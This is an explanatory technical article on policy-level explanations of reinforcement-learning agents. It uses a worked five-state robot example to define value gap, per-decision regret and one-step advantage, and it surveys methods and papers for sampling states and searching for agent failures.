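# Policy-level explanations of reinforcement-learning agents: finding where an agent acts suboptimally or with high uncertainty

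## What a policy-level explanation is

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error how to act in an environment that rewards some outcomes and penalises others. Training produces a policy, which is a rule that maps each situation to an action or to probabilities over actions. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, and nobody can tell how the agent will behave by reading the network's weights. Explainable reinforcement learning tries to make this behaviour understandable. Many of its methods explain one decision at a time, while a policy-level explanation describes the agent's behaviour over many parts of its state space. It describes which situations the agent treats alike, what the agent does in them and where it goes next. It can also show where the agent acts worse than it could and where the agent is unsure.

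### States, policies and values

The usual mathematical framework is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function $P(s'\mid s,a)$ that gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, a reward function $R$, and a discount factor $\gamma$, at most 1, which makes later rewards count for less. *Explainable RL Policies by Distilling to Locally-Specialized Linear Policies* (2025) states the standard Markov assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

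A robot navigation task with five states is small enough to work out by hand. The robot starts at a junction, $s_1$. Going left takes it through a corridor, $s_2$, to $s_3$, where the path splits into two lanes that both reach the goal. Going right takes it to a bridge, $s_4$, where it can go forward or return to $s_1$. Going forward reaches the goal with probability 0.8 and leads to a skid, $s_5$, with probability 0.2. Every action from $s_5$ ends in a fall. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal adds 10, and falling adds −9, with no discounting ($\gamma=1$). The trained agent's policy, $\pi$, is to go right at $s_1$ and forward at $s_4$.

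A rollout is one run of the agent from a chosen starting state. From $s_1$, only two kinds of rollout are possible for this agent. Four times in five, it crosses the bridge in two steps and ends with a total of 8. One time in five, it skids and falls, which takes three steps and ends with a total of −12. The average total is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × (−12) = 4.

That average is the value of $s_1$ under the policy, $V^{\pi}(s_1)$: the expected total reward from there onwards. Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025), in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write the value of any state in terms of the values of the states that can follow it:

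$$V^{\pi}(s)=\sum_{a}\pi(a\mid s)\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^{\pi}(s')\Big]$$

A state's value is found by adding the immediate reward for each possible action to the average value of the states it leads to, then averaging these sums according to how often the agent takes each action. The robot's values are easiest to calculate by starting from the end. After a skid, the robot loses 1 for the step and 9 for the fall, so $V^{\pi}(s_5)=-1-9=-10$. From $s_3$ the goal is one step away, which gives −1 + 10 = 9, and $s_2$ is one step further back, at 8. On the bridge, moving forward gives −1 + 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−10) = 5. The junction is one step before the bridge, so its value is 4, which agrees with the rollouts.

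The optimal value $V^{*}(s)$ is the expected return from $s$ if the agent takes the best available action at every step instead of following its own policy. At the junction, going left is worth −1 + 8 = 7. On the bridge, going back and then taking the corridor is worth −1 + 7 = 6, which is more than the 5 from going forward.

| State | Place | Agent's action | $V^{\pi}$ | Best action | $V^{*}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
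| $s_1$ | junction | right | 4 | left | 7 |
| $s_2$ | corridor | onward | 8 | onward | 8 |
| $s_3$ | two lanes | either lane | 9 | either lane | 9 |
| $s_4$ | bridge | forward | 5 | back | 6 |
| $s_5$ | skid | any | −10 | any | −10 |

An observer can easily miss the fault. A successful crossing earns 8, more than the 7 from the corridor. An observer who watches five rollouts has about a one in three chance (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33) of seeing no fall, and would then have good reason to think the bridge is the better route.

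The action value $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected total reward if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its own policy. $Q^{*}(s,a)$ is the expected total reward if the agent takes $a$ and then acts optimally. The two can differ a lot for the same action. For example, going back from the bridge has $Q^{*}=6$ because an ideal robot would then turn left, but $Q^{\pi}=-1+4=3$ because the actual robot would return to the junction and head straight for the bridge again.

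All these numbers come from arithmetic on known probabilities and rewards. An agent in training normally has neither; it has only the transitions it has lived through. Many algorithms therefore train a critic, a learned estimate of $V$ or $Q$, which is usually a neural network. Q-learning, one of the oldest of them, corrects its estimate after every step:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\big(r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\big)$$

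Here $r$ is the reward just received and $\alpha$ is the learning rate, the fraction of the error corrected in each update. Suppose the robot's estimates all start at 0 and $\alpha$ is 0.5. Its first trip down one of the lanes at $s_3$ brings a reward of 9, and the estimate for that lane moves to 4.5. A second trip moves it to 6.75, still well short of the true value of 9. A robot that settled on the bridge early in training would hardly ever make these trips, so its critic's estimate could stay badly wrong for the route the robot should be taking.

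Critics also differ in what they estimate. Q-learning estimates $Q^{*}$. In actor-critic methods, which train a policy and a critic side by side, the critic usually estimates the value of the current policy, $V^{\pi}$. If such a critic gives the junction a value of 4, a developer has a decent prediction of what this robot will earn from there, but can't tell from that value that 7 was available.

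### One decision or the whole policy

Suppose someone asks why the robot went right at the junction. A method for explaining single decisions looks for the features of $s_1$ on which the choice depends. When the state is an image, the result is usually a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most influenced the choice. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) gives a more exact explanation for environments with discrete states. It finds a "robustness region", the connected neighbourhood of states around the current one in which the agent would still take the same action. It also finds the smallest changes to the state that would make the agent act differently. If the robot had a speedometer and a sensor for a closed bridge, the explanation might be that it turns right at any speed and turns left only when the sensor reports a closure. This would be true and useful, but it would omit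 the skid because the skid happens one step later.

In *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Topin and Veloso (2019) observe that a trained agent can provide an action and a prediction of future reward for any state, but not the outcome of the action or the actions that will follow. A human operator therefore has to take the agent's evaluation on trust. Topin and Veloso argue that explaining one state at a time does not let a supervisor judge the agent's overall competency, so they propose a graph that groups states and shows how the agent moves between the groups.

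Liu, McCalmon and colleagues (2023), in *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions*, define a policy-level explanation as one that aims to reveal the policy for many different regions of the state space before the agent has taken any action. A saliency map can't do this because it needs a decision to explain. With a policy-level explanation, users could learn about the fall before the robot was deployed.

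With only five states, the table above is nearly enough to explain the policy. But Topin and Veloso's test problems had up to 1,073,741,824 states, too many for anyone to read in a table, so the method has to group states into regions. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) acknowledges that such explanations are summaries that leave out detail to stay readable. For example, it is reasonable to group $s_3$ and $s_4$ because both are one step from the goal, but the region's average value under the policy is then 7, which is not the value of either state. A large part of the problem is grouping states without producing such misleading averages.

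Local and policy-level explanations overlap. Elashkin and Grumberg explain single actions, but by repeating this during training they can show a policy going from erratic to stable, which is a finding about the policy. Topin and Veloso extract explanations of individual decisions from their graph of the whole policy. The main difference is that a person using a local method must already suspect a particular state. A policy-level explanation is meant to help her find that state, which is the harder task when there are a billion of them.

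### Several senses of one term

Topin and Veloso used "policy-level" in a paper's title in 2019, but they may not have coined it. In the same paper they apply the term to earlier methods, including one that uses a genetic algorithm to evolve policies small enough to read. Later authors have broadened and narrowed the term considerably, which matters to anyone searching the literature for it.

Milani and colleagues divide explanations of reinforcement-learning agents into three categories, according to the part of the agent they explain. Feature-importance explanations give the immediate context of a single action. Explanations of the learning process and decision process identify the past experiences, or the components of the environment such as the reward, that led to the current behaviour. Policy-level explanations describe long-term behaviour. These include summaries made from selected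 stretches of the agent's experience, conversions of recurrent neural networks (networks with an internal memory) into small state machines, and groupings of states into clusters. Milani and colleagues call this category important but less studied, and their table of representative publications lists nine works in it.

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning: Targets, Methods and Needs* (Saulières, 2026) appears to reach the opposite result. It covers papers up to 2024 and sorts them by what they explain: the policy, a particular sequence of interactions, or a particular action. It counts 176 works at policy level, 90 at action level and 13 at sequence level, which makes policy-level explanation the largest category.

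The two surveys differ mostly in how they classify methods. Milani and colleagues put a decision tree that imitates a neural network under feature importance, since one can follow its branches to see why it chose an action. Saulières puts the same tree under policy level, arguing that the main product is a readable form of the policy and that the explanation of any one action follows from it. Of the 176 works, 88 are interpretable policies, either trained that way from the start or fitted afterwards as a stand-in for an opaque one. Another 49 make the environment readable, for example through a reward function in the form of a tree, while 29 summarise a policy and 10 offer visual analysis. According to Saulières's notes on the groups, explanation was not the main purpose of about thirty of the 176. The works nearest to Topin and Veloso's are a small minority: nine surrogate models in the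 form of a graph, eight methods that cluster states, and three that map a network's internal representation of states. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) still describes the explanation of policies at a global level as a less mature area, which is consistent with these counts.

Cheng and colleagues have no policy level in their taxonomy. They divide the field into feature level, state level (which moments in a run mattered most), dataset level (which training experiences shaped the agent) and model level (policies that are readable by construction), and they cover policy-level work under these headings. For example, a 2016 study by Zahavy, Ben-Zrihem and Mannor clustered the internal states of a network that had learned to play Atari games and looked at how play moved between clusters. Milani and colleagues put this study at policy level, while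 Cheng and colleagues discuss it under feature level. *TREX*, a 2026 paper on agents with several objectives, uses the older and coarser split between local and global explanations, and gives policy-level explanations as an example of the global kind. Saulières concludes that the field has no agreed taxonomy, which seems right.

The narrower sense used by Topin and Veloso and by Liu and colleagues is the useful one for finding an agent's faults. A decision tree that copies the robot's policy needs two interesting rules, which are to go right at the junction and forward on the bridge. The tree predicts the robot's actions perfectly, but it leaves out the possibility of skidding and falling, and it gives a reader no reason to prefer the corridor. To expose bad behaviour, an explanation must also show the consequences of the actions, so it has to include values and transitions.

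### What it has to answer, and for whom

The practical questions are where the agent acts badly, where it is unsure, and how it gets into those places. The robot acts badly at the junction, where it gets a reward of 4 when it could get 7, and the bridge is also worth less under its policy than it could be. "Unsure" can mean either that the agent lacks training, as in the corridor this robot never uses, or that the outcome depends on chance, as on the bridge. The robot gets into trouble by going from the junction over the bridge to the skid, where no decision can help. The agent does nothing wrong at $s_5$, even though that state has the lowest value in the table.

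*Discovering Behavioral Modes in Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) groups the runs of an agent on Mountain Car, a standard test in which a car with a weak engine has to rock its way out of a valley. It uses the groups to form two hypotheses about regions where the policy fails to account for how the car moves. In the first region, the agent accelerates to the right at the start, and accelerating left for a single time step instead would raise the episode's total reward from 17 to 22. In the second, the agent switches back and forth, and a steadier push to the right would raise the total from 37 to 41. Each comparison covers one episode, so it confirms a better action for that run but doesn't establish how much of the surrounding region has the same fault. A developer can still act on such a finding, because it identifies where the agent goes wrong, what it does there, what it could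 do instead and how much reward it loses.

Different people want different parts of such an answer. A developer wants to find faults to repair, and Elashkin and Grumberg cite debugging and verification as the need for their tool. An operator, who works alongside the agent or supervises it, wants to know beforehand when to step in. For the robot that means at the junction, since on the bridge it may already be too late. Liu and colleagues write mainly for such end-users, who probably know little about reinforcement learning, and let the reader choose how large the explanation should be. Cheng and colleagues list compliance alongside trust and debugging. Compliance involves an auditor, who has to decide whether the agent is fit for use and will care about what the explanation leaves out. A list of three bad regions helps the developer, but it is of little use to the auditor without some idea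 of how much of the state space was examined.

It is hard to say how well existing methods serve any of these people, because researchers rarely ask them. Of the 238 papers that Saulières places squarely within the field, 55 report a user study, or roughly a quarter. Milani and colleagues had earlier found a similar share, 12 of 49.

An analyst first chooses which states to examine, since nobody can examine them all. The analyst then scores each chosen state for how much reward the agent gives up there and, separately, for how uncertain the agent is. Next, the analyst groups neighbouring or similar states into regions and uses the agent's moves between regions to see how it reaches the bad ones. Finally, the analyst tests the agent to see whether the suspected faults are real and whether retraining removes them, and then tests whether people understand the agent better than before.

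## Choosing which states to examine

An analyst can only score the states she has collected. If her sample misses part of the environment, the explanation leaves that part out, and a reader can't tell it apart from a part where the agent does well. Measuring each state more exactly doesn't fix this. States can come from the agent's own rollouts, rollouts with random or evenly spaced starts, the agent's training log, a generative model, a search for failures, or a complete enumeration.

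### The agent's own rollouts

The easiest way to collect states is to run a copy of the policy in an environment and record every state the agent passes through. CAPS, a method for building policy graphs, uses only 500 timesteps of such data, the length of one successful run of Cart Pole, a standard test in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart.

A thousand rollouts of the robot from $s_1$ contain 1,000 visits to the junction, 1,000 to the bridge and about 200 to the skid. They never visit $s_2$ or $s_3$, because this robot never turns left. The analyst learns that the average total is 4. More rollouts would make this estimate more precise, but would still give no total from the other route to compare it with.

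Some regions are rare for the agent without being completely out of its way. If it enters a region in a fraction $p$ of its episodes, and the episodes are independent, then $n$ episodes miss the region with probability

$$P(\text{miss})=(1-p)^{n}$$

If the agent enters a region in one of every 1,000 episodes on average, a sample of 1,000 episodes misses it with probability $0.999^{1000}\approx 0.37$, and a sample of 3,000 misses it with probability 0.05. In general, if the agent enters a region with a small probability $p$ per episode, a 95% chance of seeing it at least once takes about $3/p$ episodes. Seeing it once is also not much use. Three thousand episodes give three visits on average, and if the region contains a bridge like the robot's, there is about an even chance ($0.8^3\approx 0.51$) of no skid in three crossings.

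Adding noise to the agent's actions helps the analyst examine states that are one unusual choice away. If the robot acts at random one step in ten and has two actions to pick from, it turns left on 5% of its visits to the junction, and the analyst soon sees runs that take the corridor and earn 7. When she describes the agent's behavior, she has to separate the random moves from the agent's own. Noise helps much less with distant states, because the robot makes five such turns in a row only about once in 3.2 million attempts.

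### Random and evenly spaced starts

The analyst can also put the agent in states it would never reach by itself. If she starts the robot in the corridor, it earns 8 every time, and anyone with the floor plan can then work out that turning left at the junction is worth 7. She needs a simulator in which she can set the state, and most standard interfaces don't offer that. *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source tool that adds this ability. It wraps the two calls that nearly all such environments share, "reset", which begins an episode, and "step", which carries out an action. Users can run their own code before and after each call to set the starting state, change the environment mid-run and log what happens. The tool can't yet run tests in parallel, and its developers haven't studied environments that depend on third-party simulators such as CARLA, which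 is widely used for autonomous driving.

A grid of starting states covers a small problem evenly, but it quickly becomes too large to test as the number of variables grows. The starting pose of a simulated humanoid robot takes 47 numbers to describe. Trying only two values of each gives $2^{47}$ combinations, or about $1.4\times10^{14}$. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, ran random tests on such a robot at about 0.3 seconds each. At that speed, the grid would take more than a million years.

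Random starts avoid the explosion, but they can still take many tests to find rare failures. In Lin and colleagues' work, four well-trained agents failed between 56 and 226 times in 100,000 random tests. At the lower rate, a tester should expect to run about 1,800 tests before the first failure. Random starts can also be states that never arise in use, where the agent's behaviour matters little. Most testing methods vary only the starting configuration, so the analyst still depends on the agent to reach states in the middle of a run.

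### The training log

During training, an agent visits many states that it later learns to avoid. The robot, for example, presumably turned left a few times before it settled on the bridge. If someone kept the training log, collecting these states takes no extra work, but the log includes only the states that training happened to reach.

The outcomes in the log are less trustworthy than the states, because earlier versions of the agent produced those outcomes. Researchers who build failure predictors had nonetheless assumed that the finished agent would produce the same ones. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *DREAMTEST* by re-running the logged configurations with three finished agents. The outcome changed in 2.0% of cases for an agent that parks a car, 7.9% for one that keeps a humanoid upright, and 10.0% for DonkeyCar, which steers from camera images.

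These percentages understate the problem because most logged episodes were successes and remained so when re-run. When Xu and colleagues re-ran the recorded failures on the parking task, 71 of them, about three in five, passed. The proportion was similar for the humanoid and nearly two in five for DonkeyCar. An analyst who treated the logged failures as the agent's current faults would be wrong about a large share of them.

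A label can also change by chance, without being stale. If the robot crosses the bridge twice with the same policy, the two outcomes differ with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that labels from a single run are noisy. The log is therefore a good source of states to try again, preferably several times each.

### Generated states

A generative model can produce states that appear in neither the rollouts nor the log, and the analyst can steer it towards the kind of state she wants to see. Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019) developed this technique for agents that take images as input, in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They recorded 10,000 frames of an agent's play, with some random actions mixed in, and trained a variational autoencoder on them. This is a network that learns to compress each frame into a short code,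 here 100 numbers, and to rebuild the frame from that code. After training, it can generate new frames from new codes.

The analyst then searches through the codes. She chooses a target function $T$ of the agent's output, and gradient descent adjusts the code $x$ to make the following quantity as small as possible (leaving out a noise term):

$$E(x)=T\big(\pi(g(x))\big)+\alpha R(x)$$

Here $g$ turns the code into a frame, $R$ penalises codes that stray from the distribution the network learned, and $\alpha$ is the penalty's weight. To look for states where the agent is unsure, she could set $T$ to minus the policy's entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over actions. Rupprecht and colleagues mention uncertainty as a possible target, but the seven targets they define all use the agent's action values. One is for finding states where even the best action has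 a low value, and another is for finding states where the best and worst actions differ widely in value.

If the robot's value estimates were correct for its policy, a search targeting low values would pick the skid, where every action is worth −10. A search targeting a wide spread between action values would pick the junction, where left is worth 7 and right 4, over the bridge, where forward is worth 5 and back 3. But the search uses the agent's own estimates, so if the robot's estimate for going left is inaccurate, the junction might not stand out.

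In Seaquest, an Atari game about a submarine, Rupprecht and colleagues generated frames that gave a high value to each action in turn. Whichever action they chose, many of the frames showed a nearly empty oxygen meter, although going up is the only sensible move with so little oxygen. They then ran the agent normally and found that it mostly died of suffocation. They admit that the 10,000 recorded frames could also have revealed this, but looking at a handful of generated ones is much less work.

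Their other main example is a driving agent trained among pedestrians who crossed the road carefully. Frames with a low expected return contained other cars and traffic lights, but none showed the car about to hit a person. Rupprecht and colleagues suspected that the agent hadn't learned that hitting people was bad. A second simulation with distracted pedestrians established this fault, because the agent ran them over. The missing frames were weak evidence by themselves, since the generator had also learned from careful pedestrians and may have been unable to draw a collision.

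Generated states may also be impossible. A generator for the robot could blend its examples into a skid in the middle of the corridor, which the real floor plan rules out, so a fault there wouldn't matter. The problem is worst without a generator. When Rupprecht and colleagues adjusted the pixels directly, they got images that produced the desired output from the agent but looked nothing like the game. Their autoencoder reduces this problem because its training gives extra weight to the parts of the frame that influence the agent and penalises rebuilt frames that change the agent's output.

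Rupprecht and colleagues tested the rebuilt frames by letting agents play on them instead of real ones. The average score stayed at 14 in Pong but fell from 64 to 31 in Q*bert, so the rebuilt Q*bert frames must lack something the agent relies on. They also report that 73% of generated samples differ from the nearest training frame in more than a fifth of their pixels. These samples are new, but the game may not be able to produce them. The analyst can't check by letting the agent play on from a generated image, because the image has no corresponding simulator state.

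### Searching for failures

Search-based testing searches a simulator for starting configurations from which the agent fails. It needs an oracle, a procedure that decides whether a behaviour is wrong. The oracle can be a simple check for a fall or a crash, or a metamorphic test, which compares the agent's results on related versions of a task. Many methods use fuzzing, which makes small changes to earlier test cases and keeps the promising ones, often those with low reward.

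Reward is not very useful for finding a good agent's failures. In Cart Pole, every successful run earns the same reward, 500, so a search cannot use reward to identify which successes were close to failing. Lin and colleagues therefore ignore reward and use human knowledge of the task. Their method, Prior Random Testing (PRT), spreads its tests evenly but tries the hardest starting states first, such as a pole that is already leaning and moving fast.

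PRT builds each new test one dimension at a time. It finds the value farthest from all earlier tests in each dimension and fixes the dimension where this distance is largest. It then keeps only the earlier tests close to the chosen value and repeats these steps for the remaining dimensions. For example, if one dimension runs from 0 to 1 and earlier tests lie at 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7, PRT targets 1 next, which is 0.3 from the nearest test, and then 0.5, which is 0.2 from its neighbours. This favours the edges, where many control tasks are hardest. For Mountain Car, where the hard case is starting in the valley with no speed, Lin and colleagues shift the preference to the middle.

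They measured how many tests each method needed to find its first failure, averaged over 20 repetitions:

| Environment | Failures per 100,000 random tests | Random testing | PRT | MDPFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 226 | 492 | 63 | 2,341 |
| Lunar Lander | 164 | 533 | 70 | 616 |
| Mountain Car | 56 | 2,177 | 444 | 96 |
| Humanoid | 112 | 1,261 | 525 | 1,268 |

PRT needed between 58% and 87% fewer tests than random testing. MDPFuzz, a reward-guided fuzzer, did worse than random testing on Cart Pole but much better than PRT on Mountain Car, where low-reward runs surround the failures and lead the search to them. However, its count of 96 tests appears to exclude the 2,000 it first ran to collect its starting material. On the humanoid, PRT's lead over two of the other methods was not statistically significant.

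Lin and colleagues also mapped the failures of nine agents in the three simpler environments. Many failures formed blocks, which appeared in similar places for agents trained with different algorithms, while others were isolated points. An explanation made of regions can describe the blocks, but isolated points are harder to handle, and a search that concentrates on areas already known to contain failures tends to miss them. One of the methods they compared found many failures in Cart Pole but missed a group near one edge, and running more tests did little to help.

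Where each run is expensive, a tester can train a surrogate, a cheap model that predicts which configurations will fail, and run only the most promising ones. Earlier surrogates went straight from the configuration to a prediction of pass or fail. DREAMTEST, the method of Xu and colleagues, instead trains a world model, a network that predicts how an episode unfolds step by step, on the agent's training log. It needs the observations, actions and rewards of every step, so a log of outcomes alone isn't enough. For a configuration $c$ it imagines $K$ episodes and computes the score

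$$s(c)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{t}S_{k,t-1}\,\hat d_{k,t}\,\hat y_{k,t}$$

where $S_{k,t-1}$ is the predicted probability that episode $k$ is still running after step $t-1$, $\hat d_{k,t}$ the probability that it then ends at step $t$, and $\hat y_{k,t}$ the predicted failure if it does. A robot that starts on the bridge reaches the goal in one step with probability 0.8 and otherwise falls at the second step. Correct predictions would give 1 × 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 × 1 = 0.2, which is the true probability of a fall.

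Xu and colleagues gave every method 50 simulator runs and repeated the experiment ten times. The best versions of DREAMTEST, which average ten world models, found 14.5 new failures on parking, 21.5 on the humanoid and 12.2 on DonkeyCar. The best competing surrogates found 11.2, 17.6 and 6.8, but the difference on the humanoid was not statistically significant. Random testing found fewer than one on parking and DonkeyCar. Training one world model takes 20 minutes to an hour. Scoring 3,000 configurations with all ten then takes about 30 seconds.

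They count only new failures because many searches start from failures in the training log and can simply return them. Earlier evaluations counted these copies, a second weakness besides stale labels. When DREAMTEST guided a genetic algorithm on DonkeyCar, the search produced 36.8 failures per run on average, but 33.0 were exact copies of logged ones and only 3.8 were new. Counting all of them would have made the search look much more successful than it was. Ranking a fresh pool of candidates with the same surrogate gave 12.2 new failures.

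A configuration counts as new if any of its numbers differs from the logged one after rounding to four decimal places, which is a weak requirement. Xu and colleagues therefore also grouped the failing runs by how they unfolded, for example by how the car left the road. For an explanation, the number of groups matters more than the number of failures. DREAMTEST generally covered more groups than the other surrogates, but the genetic algorithm on DonkeyCar covered only 1.1 groups per run, compared with 4.8 for ranking.

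A failed test may also have been impossible to pass. Any test that starts the robot in the skid ends in a fall, whatever the policy does, so the failure is not evidence of a fault in the policy. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (Betten, Mazouni and colleagues, 2025) introduces Multi-Policy Test Case Selection (MPTCS), which runs many policies on each test. It keeps a test only if at least one policy passes, and scores the test's difficulty as the share of policies that fail. With 15 policies, a test that 14 fail scores 0.93, but a test that all 15 fail scores 0 and is dropped.

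In four simplified Atari games, roughly 40% to 90% of the generated tests were passable by at least one policy, depending on the game and the generator. Betten and colleagues suspect that many of the rest are unsolvable, though a test that all 15 good policies fail could still be passable. They then tried the selected tests on 20 other policies. On the tests from MDPFuzz, these policies failed about 5 to 17 percentage points more often than on tests chosen with a single policy. The selected tests therefore seem to expose weaknesses that policies for the same game share, and developers can reuse these tests. However, developers must first train several good policies, then run every one of them on every candidate test.

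A search also distorts how the agent's normal behavior appears. Gross and colleagues used Gimitest to test one publicly available Lunar Lander policy with random, evolutionary and fuzzing searches. The distributions of both failures and actions differed between the searches. The policy fired its left engine more often in the evolutionary and fuzzing tests, and its main engine more often in the random ones. A summary of the agent's behavior based on any one of these samples would partly reflect the search method.

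A search for failures will also miss some kinds of bad behaviour. If the robot's bridge were perfectly safe but three steps longer than the corridor, the robot would lose reward on every run, but the search would find no failures because every run would reach the goal.

### Checking every state

An analyst who has a complete model of the environment, with its states, actions and probabilities, may not need to sample. The method in *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2025) starts from the initial state, looks up the policy's action, adds every state that action can lead to, and repeats this for each added state until no new ones appear. A program called a model checker then computes exact probabilities from the resulting model. For the robot, this gives a fall probability of exactly 0.2 without any rollouts.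 The method also can't miss a reachable region just because the policy rarely reaches it.

The computation required depends on the number of states and transitions. Gross and Spieker apply the method to a simulated taxi with limited fuel. Finishing one job involves 12 relevant states, and finishing two involves 206, because passengers appear at random places after the first job. Larger problems can quickly exceed the computer's memory, and many environments have no such model. In that case, Gross and Spieker suggest collecting states by running the policy, which has the same limits as ordinary rollouts.

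The method is exhaustive only for states the policy can reach. Starting from $s_1$, it finds the junction, the bridge and the skid, but it misses the corridor, as the rollouts do. To include the corridor, the analyst has to follow every available action, not only the one the agent chooses. That adds two states to the robot's problem, but in Topin and Veloso's largest test problem it could mean examining over a billion states.

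### Visit frequency or equal weight

After choosing the states, the analyst must decide how much weight to give each one. A sample of rollouts automatically weights each state by how often the agent visits it, while a grid weights all states equally.

Weighting states by how often the agent visits them can give a quite different summary from weighting them equally. The value gap, $V^{*}(s)-V^{\pi}(s)$, is the reward the agent loses from a state onwards compared with the best possible behaviour. It is 3 at the junction, 1 on the bridge and 0 in the other three states. A thousand rollouts from the junction contain about 2,200 state visits, including 1,000 to the junction and 1,000 to the bridge, so the average gap per visit is (3 × 1,000 + 1 × 1,000) / 2,200 ≈ 1.8. The average over the five states with equal weight is 4 / 5 = 0.8.

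Weighting by visits measures how badly the agent does in normal use, which is what an operator usually wants to know. It also keeps rare problems in proportion, though it sometimes plays them down too much. If the agent enters a region once in 1,000 episodes and loses 20 each time, that region adds only 0.02 to the average loss per episode and will rank near the bottom of any list. The weights also change when the agent's policy changes. A robot that learned to turn left would never visit the bridge again, so its fault there would disappear from the summary even though nobody had repaired it.

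Weighting states equally measures how much of the state space has a fault. This suits an auditor, or a developer who expects the agent to start from new places after deployment. However, the result depends on what counts as one state. Splitting the two lanes at $s_3$ into separate states would lower the robot's average gap from 0.8 to 0.67 without changing its behaviour. Equal weighting also includes states that will never occur, unless the analyst removes them.

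An analyst who samples states from the whole space can later reweight the sample to match normal use, if she records how often the agent visits each state and where each sampled state came from. A sample taken only from the agent's own rollouts can't be reweighted to cover the whole space, because it lacks the states the agent didn't visit. For example, if a robot never entered a corridor during its rollouts, reweighting can't add that corridor to the data.

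## Finding where the agent acts suboptimally

After collecting the states, the analyst measures how much reward the agent loses in each one. She can measure the loss from the state onwards, the loss from the agent's single choice there, or the gain from changing that choice once. These measures differ even for the robot's five states, and an analyst who confuses them can repair the wrong decision.

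### Three measures of loss

The value gap, $V^{*}(s)-V^{\pi}(s)$, is 3 at the junction and 1 on the bridge. A positive gap means that the agent acts suboptimally at $s$ or in some later state. If the robot had to drive down a long hall to reach the junction, every state in the hall would have a gap of 3, even though the robot does nothing wrong there.

Per-decision regret, $V^{*}(s)-Q^{*}(s,\pi(s))$, is the reward lost through one choice if all later choices are optimal. After a right turn at the junction, an ideal robot would come straight back from the bridge and take the corridor, so the right turn is worth −1 + 6 = 5. The best total from the junction is 7, so the regret is 2, one for each wasted step. On the bridge, going forward is worth 5 and going back 6, so going forward has a regret of 1.

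One-step advantage, $Q^{\pi}(s,a)-V^{\pi}(s)$, is what the agent would gain by taking action $a$ once in state $s$ and then following its usual policy. Turning left at the junction has an advantage of 7 − 4 = 3. Going back from the bridge has an advantage of 3 − 5 = −2, because the robot would then head for the bridge again. An analyst who tests single changes would find the fault at the junction but miss the one on the bridge. After she corrects the junction, going back is worth 6, so its advantage becomes 6 − 5 = 1 and the same test finds the fault on the bridge.

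| State | $V^{\pi}$ | Value gap | Per-decision regret | One-step advantage of the other action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s_1$ junction | 4 | 3 | 2 | +3 (left) |
| $s_2$ corridor | 8 | 0 | 0 | no other action |
| $s_3$ two lanes | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 (other lane) |
| $s_4$ bridge | 5 | 1 | 1 | −2 (back) |
| $s_5$ skid | −10 | 0 | 0 | 0 (any) |

An analyst who sorted the states by value would start her repairs at the skid, the one place where no repair is possible.

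The regrets at the junction and on the bridge add up to 3, which is the value gap at the junction. This holds in general. Write $G(s)$ for the value gap and $\delta(s)$ for the per-decision regret, then add and subtract $Q^{*}(s,\pi(s))$:

$$G(s)=\big[V^{*}(s)-Q^{*}(s,\pi(s))\big]+\big[Q^{*}(s,\pi(s))-Q^{\pi}(s,\pi(s))\big]$$

The first bracket is $\delta(s)$. In the second, both terms begin with the same action, so the immediate rewards cancel and only the gap at the next state remains:

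$$G(s)=\delta(s)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[G(s')\big]$$

Applying this to the next state, and to the one after it, for $n$ steps gives

$$G(s_0)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^{t}\delta(s_t)\Big]+\gamma^{n}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[G(s_n)\big]$$

If the last term shrinks to zero, as it does when episodes end or when $\gamma$ is below 1 and rewards are bounded, the total loss is the expected sum of the regrets along the agent's own path. This is one form of the performance difference lemma.

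Swapping the two agents in the lemma shows that the value gap also equals the expected sum of the one-step advantages along an ideal agent's path. From the bridge, an ideal robot goes back (−2), turns left (+3) and then drives on (0 and 0). These advantages add up to 1, the gap on the bridge. If the gap is positive, at least one term in the sum must be positive, so an analyst who tests single changes in every state will always find some fault in a suboptimal agent. However, the state where the test succeeds lies on the ideal agent's path, and the real agent may never go there.

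The gain from correcting a decision can differ from its regret. Correcting only the decision at the junction recovers all 3, because the robot then never reaches the bridge. Correcting only the decision at the bridge would make the robot shuttle between the bridge and the junction forever, losing 1 with every step.

### Bugs and faults

Researchers in AI planning study the value gap in a line of work they call action-policy testing. *Debugging a Policy* (Steinmetz, Fiser et al., 2022) started this work by defining a bug as a state where some other policy would do better than the agent. Earlier testing methods counted any failure as a bug, even one the agent could not have avoided. Under the new definition, the junction and the bridge are bugs, but the skid is not.

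Steinmetz and colleagues rejected a definition based on single decisions because a policy can fail without making any single bad choice. Suppose two rooms each have a door to the goal, and an agent walks back and forth between them forever. It would receive a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, however long that took. No step has any regret, since the goal is just as reachable from the other room, but the agent never gets the reward. The whole loss is in the leftover term of the decomposition, which never shrinks. With discounting or a penalty per step, like the robot's, the pointless walking would have regret.

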